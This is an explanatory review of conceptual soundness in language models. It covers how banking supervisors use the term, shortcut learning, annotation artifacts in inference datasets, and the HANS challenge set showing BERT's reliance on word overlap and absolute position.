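# Conceptual soundness of language models: the evidence that they rely on word occurrence and absolute position

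## What conceptual soundness means and how it is tested on language

Conceptual soundness is the extent to which a machine-learning model uses features appropriate to its intended task. A feature is any property of the input that can affect the output. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyers" does not imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", because the lawyers may never have returned the visit. A language model (a neural network that learns from large amounts of text) may nevertheless label the pair as an implication. If it does, it has probably relied on the words the sentences share and given too little weight to who visited whom. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2022) gave this definition of conceptual soundness in *Exploring Conceptual Soundness with TruLens*, which presented TruLens, a software tool for explaining the behaviour of neural networks. Lu and Datta (2022) applied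 the idea to language in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, with the doctors and lawyers as their leading example.

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right. High accuracy does not show that a model is sound, because the model can get items right for a bad reason. For example, if the first sentence implies the second in most test pairs that share many words, a model can score well by counting shared words.

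Robustness is closer to soundness. Datta and colleagues treat robustness to small adversarial changes (tiny alterations to an input, made on purpose to flip the output) as a necessary condition for it. For example, if a change too slight to see turns a model's label for a picture from "dog" to "sports car", the model was hardly relying on the features that distinguish dogs. But robustness is not sufficient for soundness. A model that ignores word order is perfectly robust to reordering, so it cannot tell "The doctors visited the lawyers" from "The lawyers visited the doctors".

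Explainability concerns how well people can find out what a model relies on, and a model can be easy to explain but still unsound. Several of the same researchers drew on this distinction in *Machine Learning Explainability and Robustness*, a 2021 tutorial at the data-mining conference KDD. They argued that when an explanation method is faithful to the model, an explanation that looks poor can point to a fault in the model. When the method is unfaithful, nobody can tell whether the fault is in the model or the method.

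What counts as an appropriate feature depends on the task. Lu and Datta give the scrambled string "film the good very is", which most people would still take as praise. A model that judges film reviews largely by which words occur may therefore be relying on an appropriate feature, except when the verdict depends on which word a "not" negates. Judging whether one sentence implies another in this way will produce errors whenever the answer depends on the roles words play in a sentence.

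### The term in bank supervision

Lu and Datta took the term "conceptual soundness" from US bank supervision, citing a Federal Reserve letter of April 2011 known as SR 11-7. The letter came with the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance described how banks should check the models they use to decide on loans, value securities and measure risk. It distinguished evaluating conceptual soundness from "outcomes analysis", which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. To evaluate soundness, reviewers examined the evidence for the chosen methods and variables and compared the model with alternative theories. Where appropriate, they also changed inputs slightly to see whether the output jumped. A model that forecast loan defaults accurately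 could therefore still fail on soundness, for instance because nobody could justify its variables.

The two senses of the term differ slightly. The 2011 guidance is largely about the judgement of the people who designed a model and chose its variables. In a neural network, training does much of this selection, so someone has to find out afterwards which properties of the input matter to the output. Datta and colleagues therefore define the term by the features a model uses, regardless of what its designers intended.

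The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The attached text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the 2011 title and still includes conceptual soundness as a component of validation. Checking soundness now means assessing and documenting a model's design, its construction and the testing during its development. Design includes the assumptions, qualitative judgements and data selection. The agencies add that a review of the theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

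That clause gives attribution methods a place in bank validation. These methods give each input feature a number that measures how much it pushed the output up or down. Their place is modest because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which acts on its own. The principles still apply to other AI models, so a network that classifies customer complaints would seem to be covered and a chatbot that answers them excluded. In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for the excluded systems. That framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *OCC Issues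 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### Inference, BERT and the bag of words

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Much of the research on it uses MNLI, a dataset with about 393,000 training pairs from crowdworkers. Each pair is labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that the hypothesis follows from the premise, and contradiction means that the premise rules it out. Neutral covers all other pairs, including the example about the doctors and the lawyers.

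This research centres on BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT learns in two stages. In pretraining, the network adjusts its internal weights to predict words blanked out of ordinary text, which requires no labelled data. In fine-tuning, researchers train the network further on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, they join the premise and hypothesis into a single sequence with a special marker at the front, and a small added classifier computes the label from the network's final vector for that marker. Lu and Datta's inference experiments use BERT-Base, which has about 110 million weights and is tiny by 2026 standards.

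Pretraining rewards tracking word order, because predicting a blanked-out verb often requires knowing which noun is its subject. Fine-tuning rewards only correct labels. According to Lu and Datta, fine-tuned classifiers may fail to learn word order simply because the task does not require it. A model can learn a fair amount of grammar in pretraining and then use little of it on the task.

A bag-of-words model ignores word order completely, since its input is only the words in each sentence and their counts. Its answer for a premise p and a hypothesis h is some function f(B(p), B(h)), where B(s) is the bag of words in sentence s. If p is "The doctors visited the lawyers" and h is "The lawyers visited the doctors", then B(h) = B(p), so the model must give the same answer for (p, h) as for (p, p). But a sentence implies itself and does not imply its swapped version, so the model gets at least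 one of the two pairs wrong, however much data it is trained on.

### How a transformer receives word order

BERT is a transformer, a type of network that updates each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words. The weight of word j in word i's update comes from a dot product, q_i · k_j, where q_i and k_j are vectors that the network computes from the two words. This product doesn't depend on the words' positions. Without separate information about position, BERT would give a pair of sentences the same label however we rearranged the words within each sentence.

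Designers therefore supply the positions separately. BERT uses an absolute encoding. It learns 512 position vectors in training, one for each place, and its input for the word w at place i is e(w) + p_i, the word's vector plus the vector of its place. A relative encoding makes the attention weight depend on the distance between two words. Rotary encoding, common in newer language models, rotates q_i and k_j by angles proportional to i and j. The rotations change the dot product only through the difference between the angles, so position affects it only through j − i.

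Adding a stray symbol to the front of a sentence shifts every word one position later. This changes every word's input vector under an absolute encoding, while a relative encoding uses the distances between words, which stay the same. The grammar also stays the same, so a sound model's answer should not depend on the symbol. A model with an absolute encoding can still answer correctly, since it can learn to compare two position vectors and recover the distance between them. But it can also learn a rule such as "the subject is the second word", which works only as long as subjects appear in that position.

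### Shortcuts and the tests that expose them

That rule would be a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They describe the possible rules as nested sets. Many rules fit no data at all. Of those that fit the training data, only some also work on new data of the same kind, and only some of these, including the intended rule, keep working when the data change. Shortcuts work on new data of the same kind but fail when the data change.

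Their toy example has a small network sorting pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. It learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance when the layout changed. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, whose design makes it harder to use location, could not have taken this shortcut. The shortcuts a network learns therefore depend on its design as well as its data, which is one reason to care how a transformer encodes position.

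The fresh pictures with the old layout formed an in-distribution test, which uses data made in the same way as the training data. Such a test cannot separate the three rules, because all of them give the right answer on it. An out-of-distribution test uses data made differently, and it can separate the rules if they give different answers on that data. Language researchers build many such tests as challenge sets, in which a suspected shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. In an early failure of this kind, BERT had learned to use the presence of "not" to pick the correct line of argument more often than chance on a dataset of short arguments. When researchers removed such cues from the data, its performance dropped to chance.

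Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test should have a clear shift in the data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for current models. The third requirement makes sense for researchers with limited time, but a test chosen because models fail on it can't be used to estimate how often they fail in ordinary use. The intended solution is also open to some dispute, since they concede it is "in the eye of the beholder", though there is little to dispute in the case of the doctors and lawyers.

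Failure on a challenge set is stronger evidence than success. If the items are fair and the answers clear, consistent failure counts heavily against the idea that the model follows the intended rule. Success shows only that the model is not following the shortcut the set was built to catch, and another shortcut may produce the same answers. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology into a cautious default, which is not to credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result. They also recommend running crude models on the same test. If a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, scores well on an inference test, a good score by BERT is no evidence that BERT uses word order. The default can also lead researchers to overlook an ability the network has, because a shortcut that would explain a result may not have produced it. Deciding between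 the two explanations requires either another test on which they would predict different answers or a way to measure what the model relies on.

### The claims about BERT

Lu and Datta tried both. They first claim that BERT, after fine-tuning on MNLI, judges inference by which words occur. They tested this on HANS, a challenge set of template-made sentence pairs on which word-overlap shortcuts often fail, and scored each word's presence separately from its position. In the abstract, they say BERT uses "only" word occurrences. This overstates their results, because word order does push against the wrong answer on the pairs that are not implications, though too weakly to overturn it.

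Lu and Datta's second claim is about data augmentation, which here means adding training examples on which the shortcut fails. Augmentation raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, but by their measurements it did not fundamentally improve the model's learning of order. If they are right, a model can do better on a challenge set without learning the rule the set was meant to test.

The last claim concerns subject-verb agreement, the matching of a verb's number to its subject, in pretrained models without fine-tuning. In "the surgeons that the chef owes are short", "are" has to agree with "surgeons" even though "chef" is closer. BERT and closely related models mostly choose the right verb in such sentences. Lu and Datta suspect that the models sometimes do so using the subject's absolute position, near the start of the input, when they should use its relation to the verb. They are less consistent here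 about how sure they are. They write in the abstract that such models "may rely" on absolute positions, but drop the "may" in the list of contributions.

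## What the training data reward

Fine-tuning could teach BERT to judge inference by word occurrence only if it often predicts the right label. Researchers can check this before they examine BERT, by measuring how well crude rules predict the labels in the data.

### Answering without the premise

The simplest check is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier that is given the hypothesis but not the premise. Nobody can tell whether a premise rules out "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" without reading the premise, so this classifier should do no better than one that always gives the most common label, which is right about a third of the time if the three labels are equally common.

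Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, built one from fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text mainly by the words and pairs of neighbouring words in it. They tested it on MNLI and on SNLI, an older dataset of about 550,000 pairs with photo captions as premises. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten datasets, including these two. The accuracies were far above a third:

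| Test data | Most common label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The hypotheses contain clues to their labels because of how people wrote them. Crowdworkers read a caption, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many used the same tricks. A quick way to contradict a caption is to add "not" or "nobody", or to say that everyone is asleep. In the SNLI counts by Poliak and colleagues, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, and so were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". For entailments, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, they often added a reason or a purpose.

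Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to SNLI's instructions, which paired a sample premise about two dogs running through a field with the entailment "There are animals outdoors." No single word accounts for much of the effect, since even the most predictive words are fairly rare.

A good hypothesis-only score doesn't always come from quirks of this sort. The neural network did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, in one case by 86.6% to 65.4%. Some hypotheses in that dataset were claims that experts, or a campaign, were sentient, which anyone can judge without a premise. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, because it reflects facts about the world.

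Ordinary inference models, which see both sentences, also seem to rely to some extent on the giveaway words. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "easy" pairs, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong models of the time. The best scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy pairs and 64.1% on its hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. The gap suggests some reliance, but 64.1% is well above the one-third expected from random guessing, and the hard pairs may be harder for other reasons.

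### How often word overlap is right in MNLI

Gururangan and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut based on the words that the premise and hypothesis share, which a hypothesis-only classifier cannot reveal because it does not receive the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contained only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and MNLI showed a similar trend. They suggest that many workers wrote entailments simply by deleting words from the premise.

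McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often three overlap heuristics give the right answer in MNLI's training set. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly imply "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise implies any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

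| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 10.8% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 5.3% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 5.5% |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so the 261 pairs include the 72, which include the 58.

Even the 261 pairs may do little to discourage the lexical overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get all 133 right by learning a second crude rule, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise contains a negation, and still use the overlap rule for everything else. Of the remaining pairs, 2,158 support the overlap rule and 128, or about one in eighteen, contradict it.

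Those 128 pairs are also only about 0.03% of MNLI's training set. Fine-tuning reduces the average error over all pairs, and errors on these 128 add very little to it. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the counterexamples to be too rare to stop a model from learning the heuristics. They also conjectured that any inference dataset made by crowdworkers in this way would have the same problem.

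The supporting pairs are also rare, at about 0.5% of the training set. A model would gain little from the strict rule, which applies only when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. A model seems more likely to learn a looser rule, such as that entailment becomes more probable as the proportion of shared words rises, and to apply it to complete overlap as an extreme case.

### Which correlations count as spurious

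Researchers call a correlation spurious when a model should not rely on it, but they disagree about which correlations those are. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest view, that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no feature on its own gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i. For example, "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic review or after a "not", so a competent reader would not classify a review by that word alone.

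Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews accurately should use this. But they object to treating the resulting score as evidence that the system understands how language expresses sentiment.

They also gave a simple model of how collecting data creates these correlations. Suppose "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews, but the person who assembles the dataset discards each negative review containing it with probability r and draws another. For every positive review with the word, the dataset then keeps 1 − r negative ones on average. The share of positive reviews among those with "amazing" is therefore

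p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 1/2 when r is 0 and 2/3 when r is 1/2. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back to 1/2. It only makes the bias easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

To find such words in real data, they used a standard test of proportions. If a share p̂ of a word's n occurrences carry a certain label, and chance would give p₀, the test computes

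z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words at once, so they set a strict threshold. At that threshold, a word that occurs 100 times counts as biased if about 57% of its occurrences carry one label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36% is enough. The test flagged a very large number of words in SNLI, and "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to the neutral label.

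They then tested whether a model had learned these links. They gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the most evidence of a link to it with the 50 that had the least. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the linked words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and that the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

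Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, replied that a model has to rely on some of these features. Changing the director's name in a film review should not change the verdict, so a model should ignore the name. But removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the right label, so a model that ignored "not" would be wrong about many pairs. They separated the two cases with a pair of probabilities from the study of causation:

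- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example would lose its label if someone changed the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with a different label would gain this one if someone added the feature.

A director's name scores low on both. Negation and word overlap score high on necessity and low on sufficiency.

Joshi and colleagues show that word overlap with the premise is usually necessary for entailment, at least up to synonyms, but not sufficient. Their example premise, "The doctor was paid by the actor", entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing one word of that hypothesis usually breaks the entailment. "The teacher paid the doctor", "The actor liked the doctor" and "The actor paid the guard" are all neutral. Only a change that keeps the meaning, such as "An actor paid the doctor", preserves the entailment. Overlap is not sufficient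 because "The doctor paid the actor" overlaps with the premise just as much and does not follow from it.

A sound model should therefore use word overlap. Without comparing the words, it could not detect that a teacher appears in one hypothesis but not in the premise. When the words match, it should also check who paid whom.

For single words, the two positions are compatible. A dataset could contain "not" equally often under every label, as Gardner and colleagues would want, while the right label still depended on how "not" combined with the other words. Overlap is harder to balance this way because a hypothesis about a teacher rarely follows from a premise that mentions no teacher, so overlap would correlate with entailment in almost any natural collection of pairs. Gardner and colleagues say that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. MNLI's defect is therefore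 that it has so few pairs in which the words match but their roles differ, not that overlap correlates with entailment.

### Which of two features a model learns

A shortcut and the intended feature often both predict the labels well, and counting pairs doesn't show which one a model will learn. BERT appears to have the information it needs to avoid the overlap shortcut. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) report in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that earlier researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues proposed that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature like this depends on how easily the model can extract it after pretraining, compared with the shortcut, and on how much evidence against the shortcut the fine-tuning data contain.

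They measured the evidence as the share of training examples in which the shortcut feature appears without the intended one. To measure extractability, they trained a classifier to detect each feature and computed its minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers with the classifier's help. An easy feature has a short description because the classifier soon learns to predict most of the answers. The ratio MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended) is therefore high when the intended feature is easy to extract compared with the shortcut.

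In an artificial task, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers and could use the presence of the number 2 as a shortcut. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, it was about as easy to learn as the shortcut, and the network made no errors once counterexamples to the shortcut made up 0.1% of the training data. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its description was about a thousand times as long as the shortcut's, and the network kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data.

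The language experiments used 20 pairs of features. Models learned to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with training data in which, for instance, the grammatical sentences were also longer. For each pair, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to become almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier to extract, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. They note that this does not establish cause and effect, because they measured extractability without changing it.

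In MNLI, 261 training pairs contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. They make up about 0.07% of the training set, which is less than the smallest non-zero share of counterexamples in these experiments. The comparison is loose, because the shortcut and the intended feature coincided in all the other training examples in the experiments, whereas most entailments in MNLI do not have complete overlap.

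Pretraining can make a model more likely to use the intended feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa, a model of the same design as BERT, on sentences that a surface rule and a grammatical rule sorted equally well, to see which rule it would adopt. The researchers concluded that models can acquire a preference for the grammatical rule from pretraining, but only with a great deal of pretraining data.

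A model may rely on the easier feature even when it is less reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two hidden features. One predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. In one setting, the other was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the weight in the input. Networks relied on this second feature more than an optimal classifier would. Networks without nonlinear units showed little of this bias. A single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and adding layers made it stronger. Every transformer has many nonlinear layers, but these experiments used artificial data and images, so they do not show how strong the effect is in language.

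In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested the idea under reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce high-scoring text. They rewarded GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, for continuing a film review positively if the intended feature was present and negatively if it was absent. In one task the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the shortcut was the word "review" in front of the rating.

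When the intended feature was easier to extract, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts that separated it from the shortcut. Features that were harder to extract also required more counterexamples. The rating task required them in 5% of the training prompts, and a whitespace-counting task in 50%. But extra counterexamples did not reliably help on prompts with the intended feature and no shortcut. Some models may have learned only that the shortcut was unreliable, not the rule that should replace it.

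*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a 2026 post, reports similar behavior in newer models. Its author fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on passages in which two features always occurred together. For example, all the computer code came with Spanish text, and all the ordinary prose was in English. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model relied on the language rather than on whether the passage was code or prose. The experiments covered 37 features in 663 pairs. A single strength score for each feature predicted which of the two the model would rely on in 92.4% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

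Counterexamples helped there too, but their number mattered rather than their share of the data. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of the training set roughly fixed, so the number and the share rose together and their effects could not be separated. If the finding holds for inference, MNLI's 261 counterexamples may matter more than their 0.07% share of the data suggests. The finding is tentative, because AI tools wrote much of the code and the post's author thinks it more likely than not that at least one of the conclusions is wrong.

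### Length in fake-news and sarcasm data

Shortcuts need not involve particular words. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) studied two collections of Urdu news articles labeled real or fake. Fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35 in Ax-to-Grind, while both kinds averaged about 160 to 170 in Notri-Fact. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on each collection and tested it on both.

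The model trained on Ax-to-Grind scored 92.9% on new articles from the same collection. On Notri-Fact it called 99.7% of the articles fake and scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. Training on Notri-Fact and testing on Ax-to-Grind gave 77.3%. This is what one would expect of a model that takes long articles to be fake, since nearly every Notri-Fact article is long by the standards of Ax-to-Grind. (Haroon also reports a macro F1 score of 0.005 for the failed transfer. That appears to be the score for the "real" class alone, since the average over both classes would be about 0.34.)

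The evidence that length caused the failure is weaker than it looks. When Haroon cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words before training, accuracy on that collection fell only to 92.2%, so the model evidently did not need the full difference in length. Length also remained a cue after the cut, since a fake article of 50 words is still longer than the average real one. Training on the shortened articles and then testing on Notri-Fact would have shown more clearly whether length caused the failure, but Haroon does not report such a test. The collections also differ in subject, with more politics in Ax-to-Grind and more cricket and entertainment in Notri-Fact.

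In one of the English collections, all the real news came from Reuters. Even simple classifiers based on word counts scored 100% on new articles from that collection, probably because they recognized the agency's stock phrases. XLM-RoBERTa trained on the same collection scored 50.1% on a collection from other sources, probably because it had also learned to rely on word occurrence.

The sarcasm results provide little evidence about length. Haroon reports that a model trained on tweets gave nearly all posts from a debate forum the same label, and attributes this to the posts' greater length. But the ironic and ordinary tweets had almost the same average length, so training could not have rewarded the model for using length to tell them apart. Haroon also reports that a technical error prevented this run from being completed.

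### From the data to the model

A model could exploit a correlation in its training data, but it may not. Joshi and colleagues looked at pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. BERT got 82.5% of the non-entailments among these pairs right, and a large version of RoBERTa got 93.6%. If BERT had taken high overlap to mean entailment, it would have got nearly all of them wrong.

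These scores do not show that either model used word order. MNLI's high-overlap non-entailments often contain a negation that indicates the label, at least where the overlap is complete, so a model can classify those correctly without working out who did what to whom. BERT did far worse on HANS, where the non-entailments depend on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice.

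## The HANS test of natural language inference

McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models trained on MNLI follow the three overlap heuristics that its training pairs mostly support. Each heuristic is right about some pairs in the test and wrong about others:

| Heuristic | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
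| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" implies "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The judges heard the actors resigned" does not imply "The judges heard the actors" |
| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" implies "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept" |

Because the three heuristics are nested, one sentence pair could fall under all of them. McCoy and colleagues therefore kept the three parts of the test separate. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken run of words from the premise, and none in the subsequence part is a complete phrase or clause of the premise.

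### Building the pairs

The pairs come from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. One template produces sentences such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and pairs them with "The actor ran". For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. This gave 10,000 pairs per heuristic and 30,000 in total, half of them entailments. A model that follows the heuristics will answer "entailment" every time and get half the pairs wrong.

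Two controls make the test fairer. A model could reject "The book read the student" because books do not read, without using word order at all. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "visit". The second control concerns verbs that can take different kinds of object. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model trained only on examples of "believed" before a noun would have had little chance to learn this. McCoy and colleagues therefore used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the relevant constructions.

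HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while MNLI has three: entailment, neutral and contradiction. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction because the difference between them was often unclear. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the two may have helped each other, which suggests neutral. But somebody who says the premise usually means that the help went one way, which suggests contradiction. They took the MNLI label that the model scored highest and counted both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction scores together, or merging the two labels before training, made little difference.

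Merging the labels changes the score that guessing would earn on each type of pair. A model that picks one of the three labels at random will get a third of the entailed pairs right and two thirds of the non-entailed pairs. Its overall score is still 50%, but the baseline for non-entailed pairs is 67%.

### Four models and one pattern of errors

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. Decomposable Attention is a bag-of-words model that matches words between the two sentences. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN receives a grammatical tree for each sentence and combines the words phrase by phrase. The last was BERT. The table gives the percentage each got right:

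| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models were nearly perfect where the heuristics give the right answer and far below chance where they give the wrong one. The bag-of-words model could not have done well on both halves of the overlap part because it ignores word order, but ESIM, which has access to word order, did no better.

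BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs varied a lot by construction. It got 39% right when the premise joined two nouns with "and", as in the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". It got 49% right when the hypothesis was a clause that followed "if" or a similar word in the premise. It got 0% right on the simplest construction, in which the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object.

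BERT gets about 97% of the entailed pairs right and about 12% of the non-entailed pairs, but its overall score does not show this gap. The two halves are equal in size, so the overall score is the average of the two accuracies, or about 55%. A model that got 55% of each half right would have the same score, but its errors would show no preference for either label.

A score near 50% can also mean that a model has hardly learned the task. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, trained on only 32 SNLI examples, averaged between 50% and 57% on HANS. But the 13-billion-weight OLMo2 model averaged only 53% on SNLI, where guessing would give 50%, so its HANS score is not evidence that it uses a heuristic. BERT's HANS score is more informative because BERT scored 84% on MNLI.

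### Human accuracy

Crowdworkers found HANS harder than MNLI, but their errors looked different from the models'. McCoy and colleagues collected judgments from 95 crowdworkers, who averaged 76% accuracy, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project, who averaged 97%. An earlier study had found 92% accuracy for crowdworkers on MNLI. On HANS, the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%).

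The linguists' score makes it unlikely that many labels are wrong or that the pairs are unanswerable. The crowdworkers' errors were balanced between entailed and non-entailed pairs, which counts against the idea that people use the same heuristics. People using them would have answered nearly all of the entailed pairs correctly and few of the others.

However, McCoy and colleagues had screened the crowdworkers, discarding another 105 who missed at least one of ten control questions. The discarded participants had spent about half as long on each pair as those who were kept. Five of the control questions added a "not" to the premise, so anyone who answered "entailment" whenever the sentences looked alike would have failed them. The screening may therefore have removed some people who relied on overlap.

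Some of the constructions also mislead people. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an older psychology experiment said that Jerry had played the violin. So a model's failure on similar pairs in HANS is weaker evidence of a defect than its failure on pairs that swap the subject and object.

### One hundred runs of the same training

The 0% on swapped subjects and objects came from one trained copy of BERT. A follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

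On MNLI's development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 were right about 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. On HANS they were about equally consistent in most categories. They diverged on the non-entailed pairs in the lexical overlap part, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The table splits these pairs by construction and adds the run from the original study:

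| Construction | Example of a non-entailed pair | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 25% | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" / "The banker called the tourists" | 18% | 9% | 67% | 33% |
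| Conjunction | "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39% | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The original run was therefore at the bottom of the range on swaps, and a different shuffle of the training data could have led to a much milder conclusion about BERT. Even the best run did poorly, however, since its 66% is about what a random choice among three labels would get on these pairs.

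All the runs labeled almost every passive pair as an entailment, whichever order the hypothesis put the nouns in. Every run got at least 99% of the entailed pairs right, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists", but none got more than 4% of the non-entailed pairs right. Even the runs that often detected swapped nouns in active sentences had not learned a general rule about who did what to whom.

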